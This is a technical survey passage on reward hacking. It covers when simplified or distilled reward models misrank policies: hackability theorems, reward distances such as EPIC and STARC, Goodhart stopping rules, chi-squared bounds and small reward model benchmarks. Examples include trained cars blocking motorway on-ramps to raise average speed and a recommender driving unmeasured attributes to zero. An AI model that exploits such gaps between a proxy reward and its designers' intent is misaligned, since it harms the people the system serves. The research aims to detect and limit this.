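Most teams don't need two rankings to match in every detail. They may not mind a tie between two policies that the full model separates only slightly. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a looser relation. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, even if one reward ties policies that the other separates.

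A formal simplification must also keep every existing tie between policies and add at least one new tie. A reward that gives every policy the same value meets these conditions but is useless, so Skalse and colleagues call it trivial and look for nontrivial simplifications.

Their example of the difference is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, including none, which gives eight policies and 28 pairs of policies. The table lists the rewards for the three rooms in that order and counts what happens to the pairs.

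| Full reward | Simplified reward | Same order | Reversed | Ties added | Ties broken | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 1.5, 2 | 23 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.51 |

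(In the two rows where the full reward is 1, 1, 1, two more pairs tie under both rewards.)

Rounding 1, 1.5, 2 to 1, 1, 1 is a formal simplification. It ties the three single rooms with each other and the three pairs of rooms with each other, but keeps everything else in order, so tau-b is 22/√(28 × 22) = 0.89. When the kitchen is worth 3, the same rounding also makes one error, ranking the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, and tau-b falls to 20/√(28 × 22) = 0.81. More than half of the shortfall from 1 still comes from the six harmless ties.

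The third row shows that leaving out even the least valuable room can reverse a ranking. Without the attic, the kitchen alone (2) ranks above the attic and bedroom together, which are really worth 2.5 but now count as 1.5. Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that the omitted details should matter less, taken together, than any detail that remains. The rule works here only if the difference in value between two rooms counts as a detail. The kitchen is worth only 0.5 more than the bedroom, so dropping the attic is a formal simplification only if the attic is worth less than 0.5.

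If every room is worth 1, ignoring the kitchen never reverses the order of two robots. The robot that cleans more rooms loses at most one from its count, so it still scores at least as high as the other. Ignoring two rooms can lower its count by two, which is how the attic-only reward produces a reversal. However, the reward 1, 1, 0 is not a formal simplification, because it breaks ties. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen are equally good under the full reward, but the simplified reward ranks the attic higher. The full reward 1, 1, 1 has no useful formal simplification. Keeping the three rooms tied means giving them all the same reward, which reproduces the full ranking if that reward is positive, ties everything if it is zero, and reverses the ranking if it is negative.

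Breaking a tie does no harm to a team that only wants a good policy, since the tied policies are equally good. But it can do harm when developers simplify a reward in stages. Suppose the full reward is 1, 1.5, 2. One engineer rounds it to 1, 1, 1, and a colleague later drops the kitchen, leaving 1, 1, 0. Neither change reverses the order of any two policies relative to the reward it replaced, but together they reverse four pairs relative to the full reward, including the kitchen alone against the attic alone.

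A chain of formal simplifications can't have this problem. Skalse and colleagues also show that two formal simplifications of the same full reward are never hackable with respect to each other. So if two simplified models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, at least one of them is not a formal simplification. The team can check this without running the full model. If the two models agree on the order, however, both can still be wrong.

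### Why large sets of policies leave no room

The eight cleaning policies never act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, chosen at random, earns 1.15 a day on average under the full reward of 1, 1.5 and 2, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 2. Under the rounded reward the random policy earns 1.1 and the kitchen policy earns 1, so their order is reversed. The rounding is a formal simplification for the original eight policies, but not once the random policy is added.

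Pass/fail grading can misorder policies for the same reason. With a pass mark of 0.5, a policy whose outputs are always worth 0.55 passes every time. A policy whose outputs are worth 0.95 half the time and 0.40 otherwise passes only half the time, although its average is higher, at 0.675. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example, in which a step function replaces a smooth, bell-shaped reward.

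Their main theorem covers any set of policies rich enough to contain an open set, which means, roughly, that the set includes at least one policy along with all the policies sufficiently similar to it. If two rewards never rank two policies in such a set in opposite orders, they must rank all its policies identically, unless one of the rewards is trivial, so no useful simplification in the formal sense exists on these sets.

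The argument is geometric. If a prompt has three possible outputs, which the full model scores at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always produces the same output, and each interior point is a mixture of all three. Because a policy's value is linear in its probabilities, policies with equal value under the full model lie on parallel lines across the triangle. Policies with equal value under the squared scores also lie on parallel lines, but these are at an angle of about 13 degrees to the first set if the triangle is equilateral.

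Both lines can be drawn through any policy inside the triangle. Unless they coincide, they cross at that policy and form two narrow wedges on opposite sides of it. A policy in either wedge is better than the chosen one under one model and worse under the other. If the lines coincide, the models have the same ties and rank all policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. Opposite orders would misorder every pair that isn't tied, so the orders must be identical.

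For agents that take many steps, each policy is a point whose coordinates are visit counts, and flat surfaces replace the lines. Skalse and colleagues have to prove that similar policies also fill out a region in this space, because mixing the action probabilities of two policies is not the same as mixing the policies themselves. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once to pick a direction and keeps walking behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. Once they have shown that the policies fill out a region, agreement near one policy extends to the whole set because total reward is linear in the visit counts.

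The result still holds if a team considers only good policies. The wedges have the same angle however close to the policy one looks, so restricting attention to a small region doesn't remove them. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for the set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best. They also prove it for nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose some action with at least a given probability below 1.

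The theorem does not establish how common the reversals are. In the triangle, the two wedges take up about 7% of the directions around a point, so a small random change to a policy has about a 7% chance of raising its value under one model and lowering it under the other. A better simplified model would have narrower wedges. But training does not move in random directions, so a system that optimises the simplified score may move into a wedge far more often than 7% of the time.

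### What is possible for a finite set

The prospects are better when the set of policies is finite, as when a team chooses among ten finished versions. Skalse and colleagues prove that every full reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. If we gradually change the full reward into its negative, every strict preference eventually reverses. Some pair must be the first to change, and it must tie before it can reverse. The reward at that tie is the partner.

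This works as long as the path avoids any reward that ties all the policies at once. Such a path exists when the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. Skalse and colleagues state the theorem for any set containing two policies with different visit counts, but it needs a slightly stronger condition. If the set consists of just two policies that the full reward separates, any reward that ties them ties the whole set.

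A formal simplification must also preserve ties, and each tie restricts how the reward can change. Let m be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and k the number of independent directions in which tied policies' visit counts differ. A non-trivial formal simplification exists exactly when k ≤ m − 2. For the cleaning robot, with one coordinate per room, m is 3. The reward 1, 1.5, 2 has no ties, so k is 0 and a non-trivial simplification exists. Under the reward 1, 1, 1, the robot can swap the attic for the bedroom or the bedroom for the kitchen without changing its reward, so k is 2 and no non-trivial simplification exists.

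If the ten versions all have different values, k is 0, and a formal simplification exists whenever m is at least 2. This result has limited practical use because the proof builds the simplified reward from the full reward and the policies' visit counts, which the team could use to compute the full ranking directly. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that distillation or rounding would produce such a reward.

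Nor can a developer choose freely which policies to tie. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the action is simply the choice of the next state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. Write J₀₁ for the value of the policy that chooses 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and similarly for the other three deterministic policies. Whatever the reward, the visit counts imply that

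J₀₀ + J₁₁ = 1.5 · J₀₁ + 0.5 · J₁₀.

For example, the two values on the left can't both be higher than the two on the right, because the two sides would not be equal. Of the 24 strict orders of the four policies, only 12 are possible under any reward. In each of those, exactly two of the six pairs can tie without forcing all four policies to tie. In the order J₀₀ < J₀₁ < J₁₁ < J₁₀, the first two policies can tie, but tying the middle two turns the equation into J₀₀ = ½J₁₁ + ½J₁₀. The lowest value would then equal the average of two values at least as high, which is possible only if all four are equal. So even a developer who can choose any reward may be unable to treat two policies as equal and keep the rest of the order.

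### Omitted features and limited resources

The reversals in the cleaning example cause only small losses, because cleaning one room never makes another dirtier. The loss can be far larger when a system has limited resources and can improve the terms in its reward by sacrificing the missing ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a designer always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint limits how much of them is possible at once. The system's reward depends on only some of these attributes.

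Their example is a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the full utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the simplified reward includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows how a recommender changes from one possible starting point. No attribute can fall below zero.

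| Version | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Simplified value | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The simplified reward ranks the first two versions correctly but ranks the third, which is the worst, highest. A team that tested it only on early versions would have found that it agreed perfectly with the full utility. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the full utility also rose and then fell, whichever pair of attributes the reward included.

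They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources on something included in its reward. This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. But the full utility can fall below any given level if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

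The main assumption is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. In the table, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two with 0.07, so shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises total utility. At the second version all four are at 0.1, and from then on the same shift lowers it.

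This suggests two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting the omitted attributes. If they stay at their starting values, they add the same amount to every policy's utility, so the simplified reward can reproduce the full ranking exactly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The other is to revise the reward at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. They prove that each round then improves the full utility, provided the system moves slowly enough between revisions and doesn't waste resources. The recommender's designer would have to revise the reward at the second version.

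The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't assume diminishing returns, so it covers many more environments, but it only guarantees that at least one pair of policies is misordered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, under stronger assumptions, that optimising the simplified reward leads towards the bad policies and that the loss can be enormous.

### The objection that the definition is too strict

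A single misordered pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely anyone is to encounter those policies. Almost every learned reward model fails this standard. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict".

Their main concern is that it treats two kinds of mistake alike. A policy with a high simplified value and a low full value is dangerous, because training may find it. A policy that the simplified reward undervalues is usually harmless, because training is unlikely to reach it. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which will not learn to solve climate change by accident. But they add that simple undervalued policies can still cause trouble. If these appear early in training, the two rewards may seem to rise together for a while, which builds trust in the simplified reward before the full reward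 starts to fall.

They defend the strict definition as a starting point for theory. Nobody can predict which policies reinforcement learning will pass through, so they make no assumption about its path. A guarantee that covers every pair of policies holds whatever the training algorithm does. They also stress that hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking in practice.

They suggest two ways to relax the definition. The first is to ignore misordered pairs whose full values differ by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, rounding the rewards 1, 1.5, 3 to 1, 1, 1 would meet the relaxed definition for the eight cleaning policies, because the full values of the only misordered pair differ by 0.5. The second is to count the misordered policies, weighting each by the chance that training encounters it, which requires a model of how training explores.

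The objection is weaker for a team that ranks finished policies. Such a team already has all its candidates, and wrongly rejecting the best one does as much harm as wrongly choosing a worse one by the same margin, so treating both mistakes alike is reasonable. But requiring the order to hold for every possible policy is too strict when the team is comparing only ten. For training, Skalse and colleagues more cautiously recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

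## Bounds on how badly policies can be misranked

A simplified model that misorders two policies does little harm if the full model assigns them almost equal value. A team therefore often needs only a bound on how much a misordering can reduce value under the full model.

The simplest bound assumes only that the simplified score is within e of the full score on every output. A policy's value is an average of scores, so its simplified value J′ is also within e of its full value J. The simplified model can lower the better policy's value by at most e and raise the worse policy's value by at most e, so two policies more than 2e apart under the full model keep their order. Likewise, if the simplified values differ by more than 2e, the full model must rank the policies in the same order. Given e, a team can check this gap without running the full model.

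### Rounding, and errors with no known limit

Rounding scores to the nearest 0.1 changes each by at most 0.05, so policies whose average scores differ by more than 0.1 keep their order. Policies with a slightly smaller gap can change places. Suppose all of policy A's outputs score 0.749, while 99% of policy B's score 0.651 and the other 1% score 0.751. After rounding, A averages 0.7 and B averages 0.701, although A's unrounded average is higher by 0.097.

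On a five-point scale from 0 to 1, the safe gap grows to 0.25. For pass/fail grading with a pass mark of 0.5, the safe gap is 1, the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. These gaps are for the worst case. If each policy's scores spread smoothly over several steps of the scale, most of the upward and downward rounding cancels.

Errors shared by all policies cancel when the policies are compared, so only the spread of the errors can change the ranking. For example, always rounding down to a multiple of 0.1 produces errors between −0.1 and 0, so a gap of 0.1 between two policies is enough to preserve their order. A bound based only on the maximum size of the error would require a gap of 0.2.

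Reward errors add up when an agent takes many steps. *STARC* (Skalse et al.) proves that if the simplified reward is within e of the full reward at each step, a policy's value under the simplified model is within e/(1 − γ) of its value under the full model, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, each policy's value can be off by up to 20e, so two policies are guaranteed to keep their order if their values differ by more than 40e.

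A team can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause, but can only search for the largest error in a distilled network. If 10,000 sampled outputs contain no error above e, larger errors probably affect fewer than 0.03% of outputs sampled the same way, but a policy may produce those outputs every time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject a uniform limit on the error for this reason. They study reward hacking, in which training on an imperfect reward makes a policy worse under the true one, and find that in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

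### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An alternative is to compare the two rewards as a whole, after removing the differences that can't affect the ranking. The usual method has three steps, which are easiest to follow when each prompt gets one answer:

1. Subtract from each score the average score for that prompt, which removes any offset.
2. Divide the results by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes any difference in scale.
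3. Measure the distance between the two lists of numbers that remain.

In this example, the earlier simplified model that doubles only the mathematics scores rates two possible answers to each of two equally frequent prompts, one mathematics prompt and one essay prompt.

| | Maths, first answer | Maths, second answer | Essay, first answer | Essay, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
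| Simplified score | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Full, after step 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Simplified, after step 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Full, after step 2 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.59 | 0.59 |
| Simplified, after step 2 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

The distance between the last two rows is 0.34, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for exactly opposite ones. The first step would have removed the difference if the simplified model had added 5 to every essay score, and the second step would have removed it if the model had doubled every score.

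For agents that take many steps, the first step is harder, because it must also remove potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward without changing the ranking. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

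Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn from distributions that the developer chooses. Raising the potential Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

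EPIC draws the states s and s′ independently, so it includes transitions that can't happen. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a similar formula but, as Skalse and colleagues describe it, draws the random next states from the environment's transitions. Neither removes S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward between the possible results of an action.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes both. It is a family of distances, and its most practical version replaces each reward with

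E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a random result of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. When each prompt gets one answer, V is just the average score for the prompt, as in the table.

EPIC and STARC distances both obey the triangle inequality, so developers who simplify a model in stages can add the distances between stages to bound the total. If a distilled model is within 0.1 of the full model, and its low-precision copy is within 0.05 of the distilled model, the copy is within 0.15 of the full model. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property to reduce the computation needed for evaluation. A team could compare a reward that is slow to compute with one faster stand-in, then compare many other candidates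 with the stand-in alone.

### What a small distance guarantees

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For distances above zero, Skalse and colleagues define two properties. A distance D is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the simplified reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A,

J(A) − J(B) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · D(R, R′).

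The left side is the full value lost by choosing B, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest full values any policy can reach. A small distance therefore limits the loss from every comparison, including choosing a policy that is optimal under the simplified reward.

A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J′(B) ≥ J′(A) has

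J(A) − J(B) ≥ L · (J_max − J_min) · D(R, R′).

The distance must also be zero if each reward gives all policies the same value. Completeness rules out cases where two rewards are far apart but choosing between policies by one reward never loses much under the other. U and L depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards.

In the mathematics and essay example, a policy that gives the second answer to both prompts has a full value of 0.70. Another policy, which always gives the worse essay but gives the better mathematics answer three times out of four, has a full value of 0.625. The simplified model ties them at 1.05, so using it to choose between them could lose 0.075 in full value. This is the largest possible loss for any pair of policies in the example, and equals 30% of the range between the best and worst policies.

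All STARC distances are sound and complete. The proof of soundness uses the 2e bound. After the first two steps, the values of any policy under the two rewards differ by at most a constant times D. Choosing between two policies by the simplified reward can therefore lose at most twice that much value, and converting back to the original scale gives the formula. To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues look for two policies that have equal value under the simplified reward but behave as differently as possible. The wider the angle between the two rewards, the more these policies differ in value under the full reward.

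EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Suppose an agent sends requests and gets a reply half the time, no matter what it does. Both rewards add 100 for a reply and subtract 100 for silence, which averages to zero for every policy. The full reward also adds 1 for a polite request, while the simplified reward subtracts 1. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is close to zero because they are nearly identical on each transition.

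Gleave and colleagues prove a bound for EPIC, but they measure the loss relative to the size of the reward. In this example the reward's size is about 100, and the best and worst policies differ by only 1 per request, so even choosing the worst policy counts as a small loss. Skalse and colleagues argue that the range between the best and worst policies is the more relevant scale.

EPIC distance can also be above zero for two reward functions that rank policies identically. Suppose both are positive for one action in one state, whichever state follows, and zero everywhere else. Both then rank policies by how often they take that action, but their EPIC distance is above zero if they distribute the reward differently across the possible next states. DARD is not complete either, because rewards on impossible transitions can affect it. Skalse and colleagues also note that nobody had proved a bound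 on the loss for DARD.

EPIC, however, is meant to work even if the environment is unknown or later changes. Suppose a user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward puts C ahead of B. An agent goes to A under either reward, so the mistake matters only if A becomes unreachable. A distance tied to an environment where A is always available could miss the mistake. But Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance that ignores the environment can be complete, because every policy is equally good in an environment where actions have no effect.

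### Testing the distances

Skalse and colleagues compared how well different distances between rewards predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of known rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a γ of 0.95. They also produced closer pairs by mixing random rewards in varying proportions, since two random rewards are usually almost unrelated. They measured regret by finding the best policy for each reward, calculating how much it lost under the other reward as a share of the possible range, and averaging the two losses.

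The table shows the correlation between distance and regret for six methods, all of which use the L2 norm to measure size and distance.

| Harmless differences removed | Scale removed | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.304 |
| None | Yes | 0.618 |
| Shaping (EPIC) | Yes | 0.778 |
| Shaping (DARD) | Yes | 0.782 |
| Shaping and redistribution (STARC) | Yes | 0.856 |
| Shaping and redistribution | No | 0.146 |

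STARC did best, but only with its second step. This partly reflects the test's design, since the researchers multiplied most of the random rewards by a random factor of up to 10. The measures of size and distance also mattered. Using sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one combination of measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's first step to 0.052.

The regret in this test comes from policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards, so the correlations don't show how often a simplified reward would misrank ten imperfect policies. The test also uses random rewards, and the differences between them may not resemble the errors of a distilled model.

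In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues tested this in Reacher, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves its fingertip to a target, by comparing the standard reward with four others. The true distance to a version with added potential shaping is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The order is as expected, so such estimates might help a team choose between two simplified models. They would be useless in the soundness formula, where a distance of 0.9 would allow a huge loss even between rewards that rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too high because the method adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the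 distance.

### Which pairs an angle can reverse

Soundness gives one limit for all pairs of policies, whereas *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out which pairs are at risk. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, and treats each reward as a vector with one coordinate for each state-action pair. After removing the parts that can't affect the ranking, it measures the angle θ between the two reward vectors. An angle of 0° means identical rankings and 180° means opposite ones.

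Suppose the simplified reward ranks B above A. Write d_A and d_B for the policies' visit counts. If the full reward is within θ of the simplified one, it cannot reverse the pair when

(J′(B) − J′(A)) / ‖d_B − d_A‖ ≥ sin(θ) · ‖R′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of an arrow and R′ is the simplified reward without its irrelevant parts. If the left side is smaller, some reward within θ does reverse the pair. The condition therefore depends on how much simplified value separates the policies relative to how differently they behave. Two policies that behave almost identically need only a small gap, because there is little room for the models to disagree about them.

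In the mathematics and essay example, θ is about 19°, the length of R′ is 0.354, and the right side is 0.118. Always choosing one answer per prompt gives four policies and six pairs. The left side is 0.28 for the pairs that differ only on the mathematics prompt, 0.21 for those that differ only on the essay, and 0.35 for the best and worst policies. All five of these pairs exceed 0.118, so they are safe from misranking. The remaining pair is the policy that gives the first answer to both prompts and the policy that gives the second answer to both. Its left side is 0.05, and the simplified model misorders it.

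A team with access to the full model can estimate θ by scoring a sample of outputs with both models. The cosine of θ works like a correlation. High correlations guarantee less than they appear to, because sin(θ) is still 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. It falls to 0.014 only when the correlation reaches 0.9999.

The same condition gives a rule for when to stop training on a simplified reward. At first, training can move the policy in whatever direction raises the simplified value fastest. If θ is below 90°, the full value rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action whose probability is already zero, and training has to change direction. Each change of direction reduces the simplified value gained per unit of change in behaviour and makes the full value more likely to fall. Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the gain per unit drops below sin(θ)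 · ‖R′‖.

They tested the rule with random pairs of rewards in small simulated environments where the full reward was known. Without the rule, the full value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within θ might start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. If the training method doesn't follow the assumed path, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the full value still won't fall. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds.

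### Small errors on the test data

Developers usually know a simplified model's average error on a set of test outputs, but the policies they want to rank may produce different outputs. Suppose a distilled model matches the full model on all but 1 in 1,000 test outputs, which it scores 1 and the full model scores 0.1. Its average error is 0.0009. But if training finds a policy that always produces such outputs, the distilled model scores that policy 1 and ranks it above a policy with a full-model score of 0.95. Choosing the higher-ranked policy then lowers the full-model score by 0.85.

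The loss depends on how far the policy departs from the test data. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test data, and suppose the policy produces no prompt and output more than K times as often as they appear there. Then

|J′ − J| ≤ Kε.

Two policies that meet this condition keep their order if their values differ by more than 2Kε. In the example, K is 1,000 and Kε is 0.9, which equals the error in the policy's value. Collecting more test data of the same kind makes the estimate of ε more precise but leaves K unchanged.

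The EPIC bound contains a similar constant. If the transitions used to compute the distance cover those of both optimal policies to within a factor of K, then the optimal policy for the simplified reward loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

under the full reward, where D is the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues show that if all transitions are equally likely in the data, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the environments in the STARC experiment this limit is 4,096, and with a γ of 0.95 the bound multiplies the distance by up to 1.3 million times the size of the reward. It does prove that the loss shrinks to zero with the distance, but it says little about the loss at any distance that a team is likely to measure.

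K grows quickly when the outputs are text. If training makes each token (a word or piece of a word) of a 500-token answer 2% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times more probable. A team that wants to rank ten finished versions can keep K small by drawing equal numbers of test outputs from each version. Every output then appears in the mixture at least a tenth as often as in any one version's outputs, so K is at most 10. This bound does not cover versions trained later.

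### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues assume a positive correlation r between the two rewards on the outputs of a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, rather than a limit on the error everywhere. They argue that people choose rewards this way in practice. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable substitute for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars stuck on the ramps behind the self-driving cars waited indefinitely.

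Their bound compares a new policy π with the base policy:

(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [(J′(π) − J′(base)) / σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the full and simplified rewards on the base policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, minus 1, where the average is taken over the new policy's outputs. For agents that take many steps, visit frequencies replace these probabilities. χ² is infinite if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does.

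Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy produces a certain kind of output 10% of the time instead of 1%, while the relative frequencies of all other outputs stay the same. Then χ² is 0.82, and the last term of the bound is 0.39. If the simplified value rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the full value must rise by at least 0.12. If the new policy instead produces only that kind of output, χ² is 99, and the simplified value would have to rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the full value.

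The bound guarantees an improvement under almost the same condition as the angle theorem. Since r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. √χ² is a distance between the two policies' behaviour that gives more weight to changes in outputs the base policy rarely produces. This weighting lets the team measure r on the base policy's outputs alone. It also means the theorem can hold despite large errors on rare outputs, as long as the new policy doesn't produce them much more often.

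The bound suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the simplified value during training. Developers of language models normally subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the trained policy and the base policy. The logarithm makes it much less sensitive to outputs that are very rare under the base policy. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives once in a hundred times, the KL divergence is 4.6 and √χ² is about 10. If the base policy gives that answer once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while √χ² is about 1,000.

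For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often the policies reach each situation, not only which actions they choose there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked like a small change in policy but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy to relax the definition of a hackable reward. They call a correlated reward hackable only if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower full value than the base policy. One trivial reversal is therefore no longer enough to make a reward hackable, but the definition is too lenient for a team that wants a ranking. A simplified model could put ten improved versions in exactly the wrong order and still not be hackable under this definition, provided its optimal policy beat the base.

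One of the five tests used a large reward model as the reference and replaced it with a smaller one. The two models' scores were correlated on the base policy's outputs, but training the policy to maximize the smaller model's reward without a penalty lowered its average score under the larger model from 16.37 to 9.16.

The bound extends to two policies that both differ from the base, with a similarly weighted distance between them in place of √χ². For language models from different developers, this distance is usually very large, because one model will almost never write the other's answers word for word. The bound is then too loose to guarantee the ranking, even if the simplified model happens to rank the two correctly. The bound is more useful for comparing a model with a version of itself after a small amount of further training.

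## Smaller, distilled and coarser reward models

The bounds on misranking depend on how large a simplified model's errors are and which outputs they affect, and both depend on how the developer simplified the model. Researchers have measured such errors for smaller networks, low-precision copies and coarse scores. However, none of the studies discussed here compares how a full reward model and a reduced version of it rank the same set of policies. Such a test may exist elsewhere, for instance for distilled verifiers, which check whether an answer is correct. Most of the evidence concerns choices between single outputs, so it bears on policy rankings only indirectly.

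### Fewer parameters

The effect of size is clearest among reward models that share a training recipe. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a curated set of 26 million preference pairs. The table shows the four that they built on Qwen3, a family of open language models. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model picks the best of four responses to a prompt. RM-Bench uses pairs of responses, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports scores on it by difficulty. Each hard pair has a correct answer in a plain style and a wrong answer in a more elaborate one.

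| Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion | 75.5 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 78.2 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

Going from 8 to 4 billion parameters lowers the RewardBench 2 score by 2.7 points. On RM-Bench, the smallest model trails the largest by only 1.6 points on easy pairs but by 15.3 on hard ones. This matters for ranking policies because, if elaborate formatting misleads a small model, the model will overrate any policy that formats its wrong answers elaborately, and averaging over more outputs will not remove the error.

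The starting model and the data matter too. The 8-billion-parameter model that the same team built on Llama 3.1 scores 86.5 on the hard pairs, so changing the starting model made about as much difference as a thirteenfold change in size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 75.2 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for INF-ORM, an older reward model with 70 billion parameters. Scores also don't rise steadily with size on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 72.9 and the 4-billion one scores 69.5.

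All these scores measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels, so they are weak evidence of whether a small model agrees with a large one. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran the same models on 2,985 pairs from the original RewardBench. The 4-billion and 8-billion models got 94.9% and 95.1% right. They could disagree on as few as 0.2% of pairs, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, or as many as 10%, if their mistakes never overlap. For the smallest and largest models, the possible range is 7.5% to 17.4%. Finding the actual rate requires running both models and comparing their choices.

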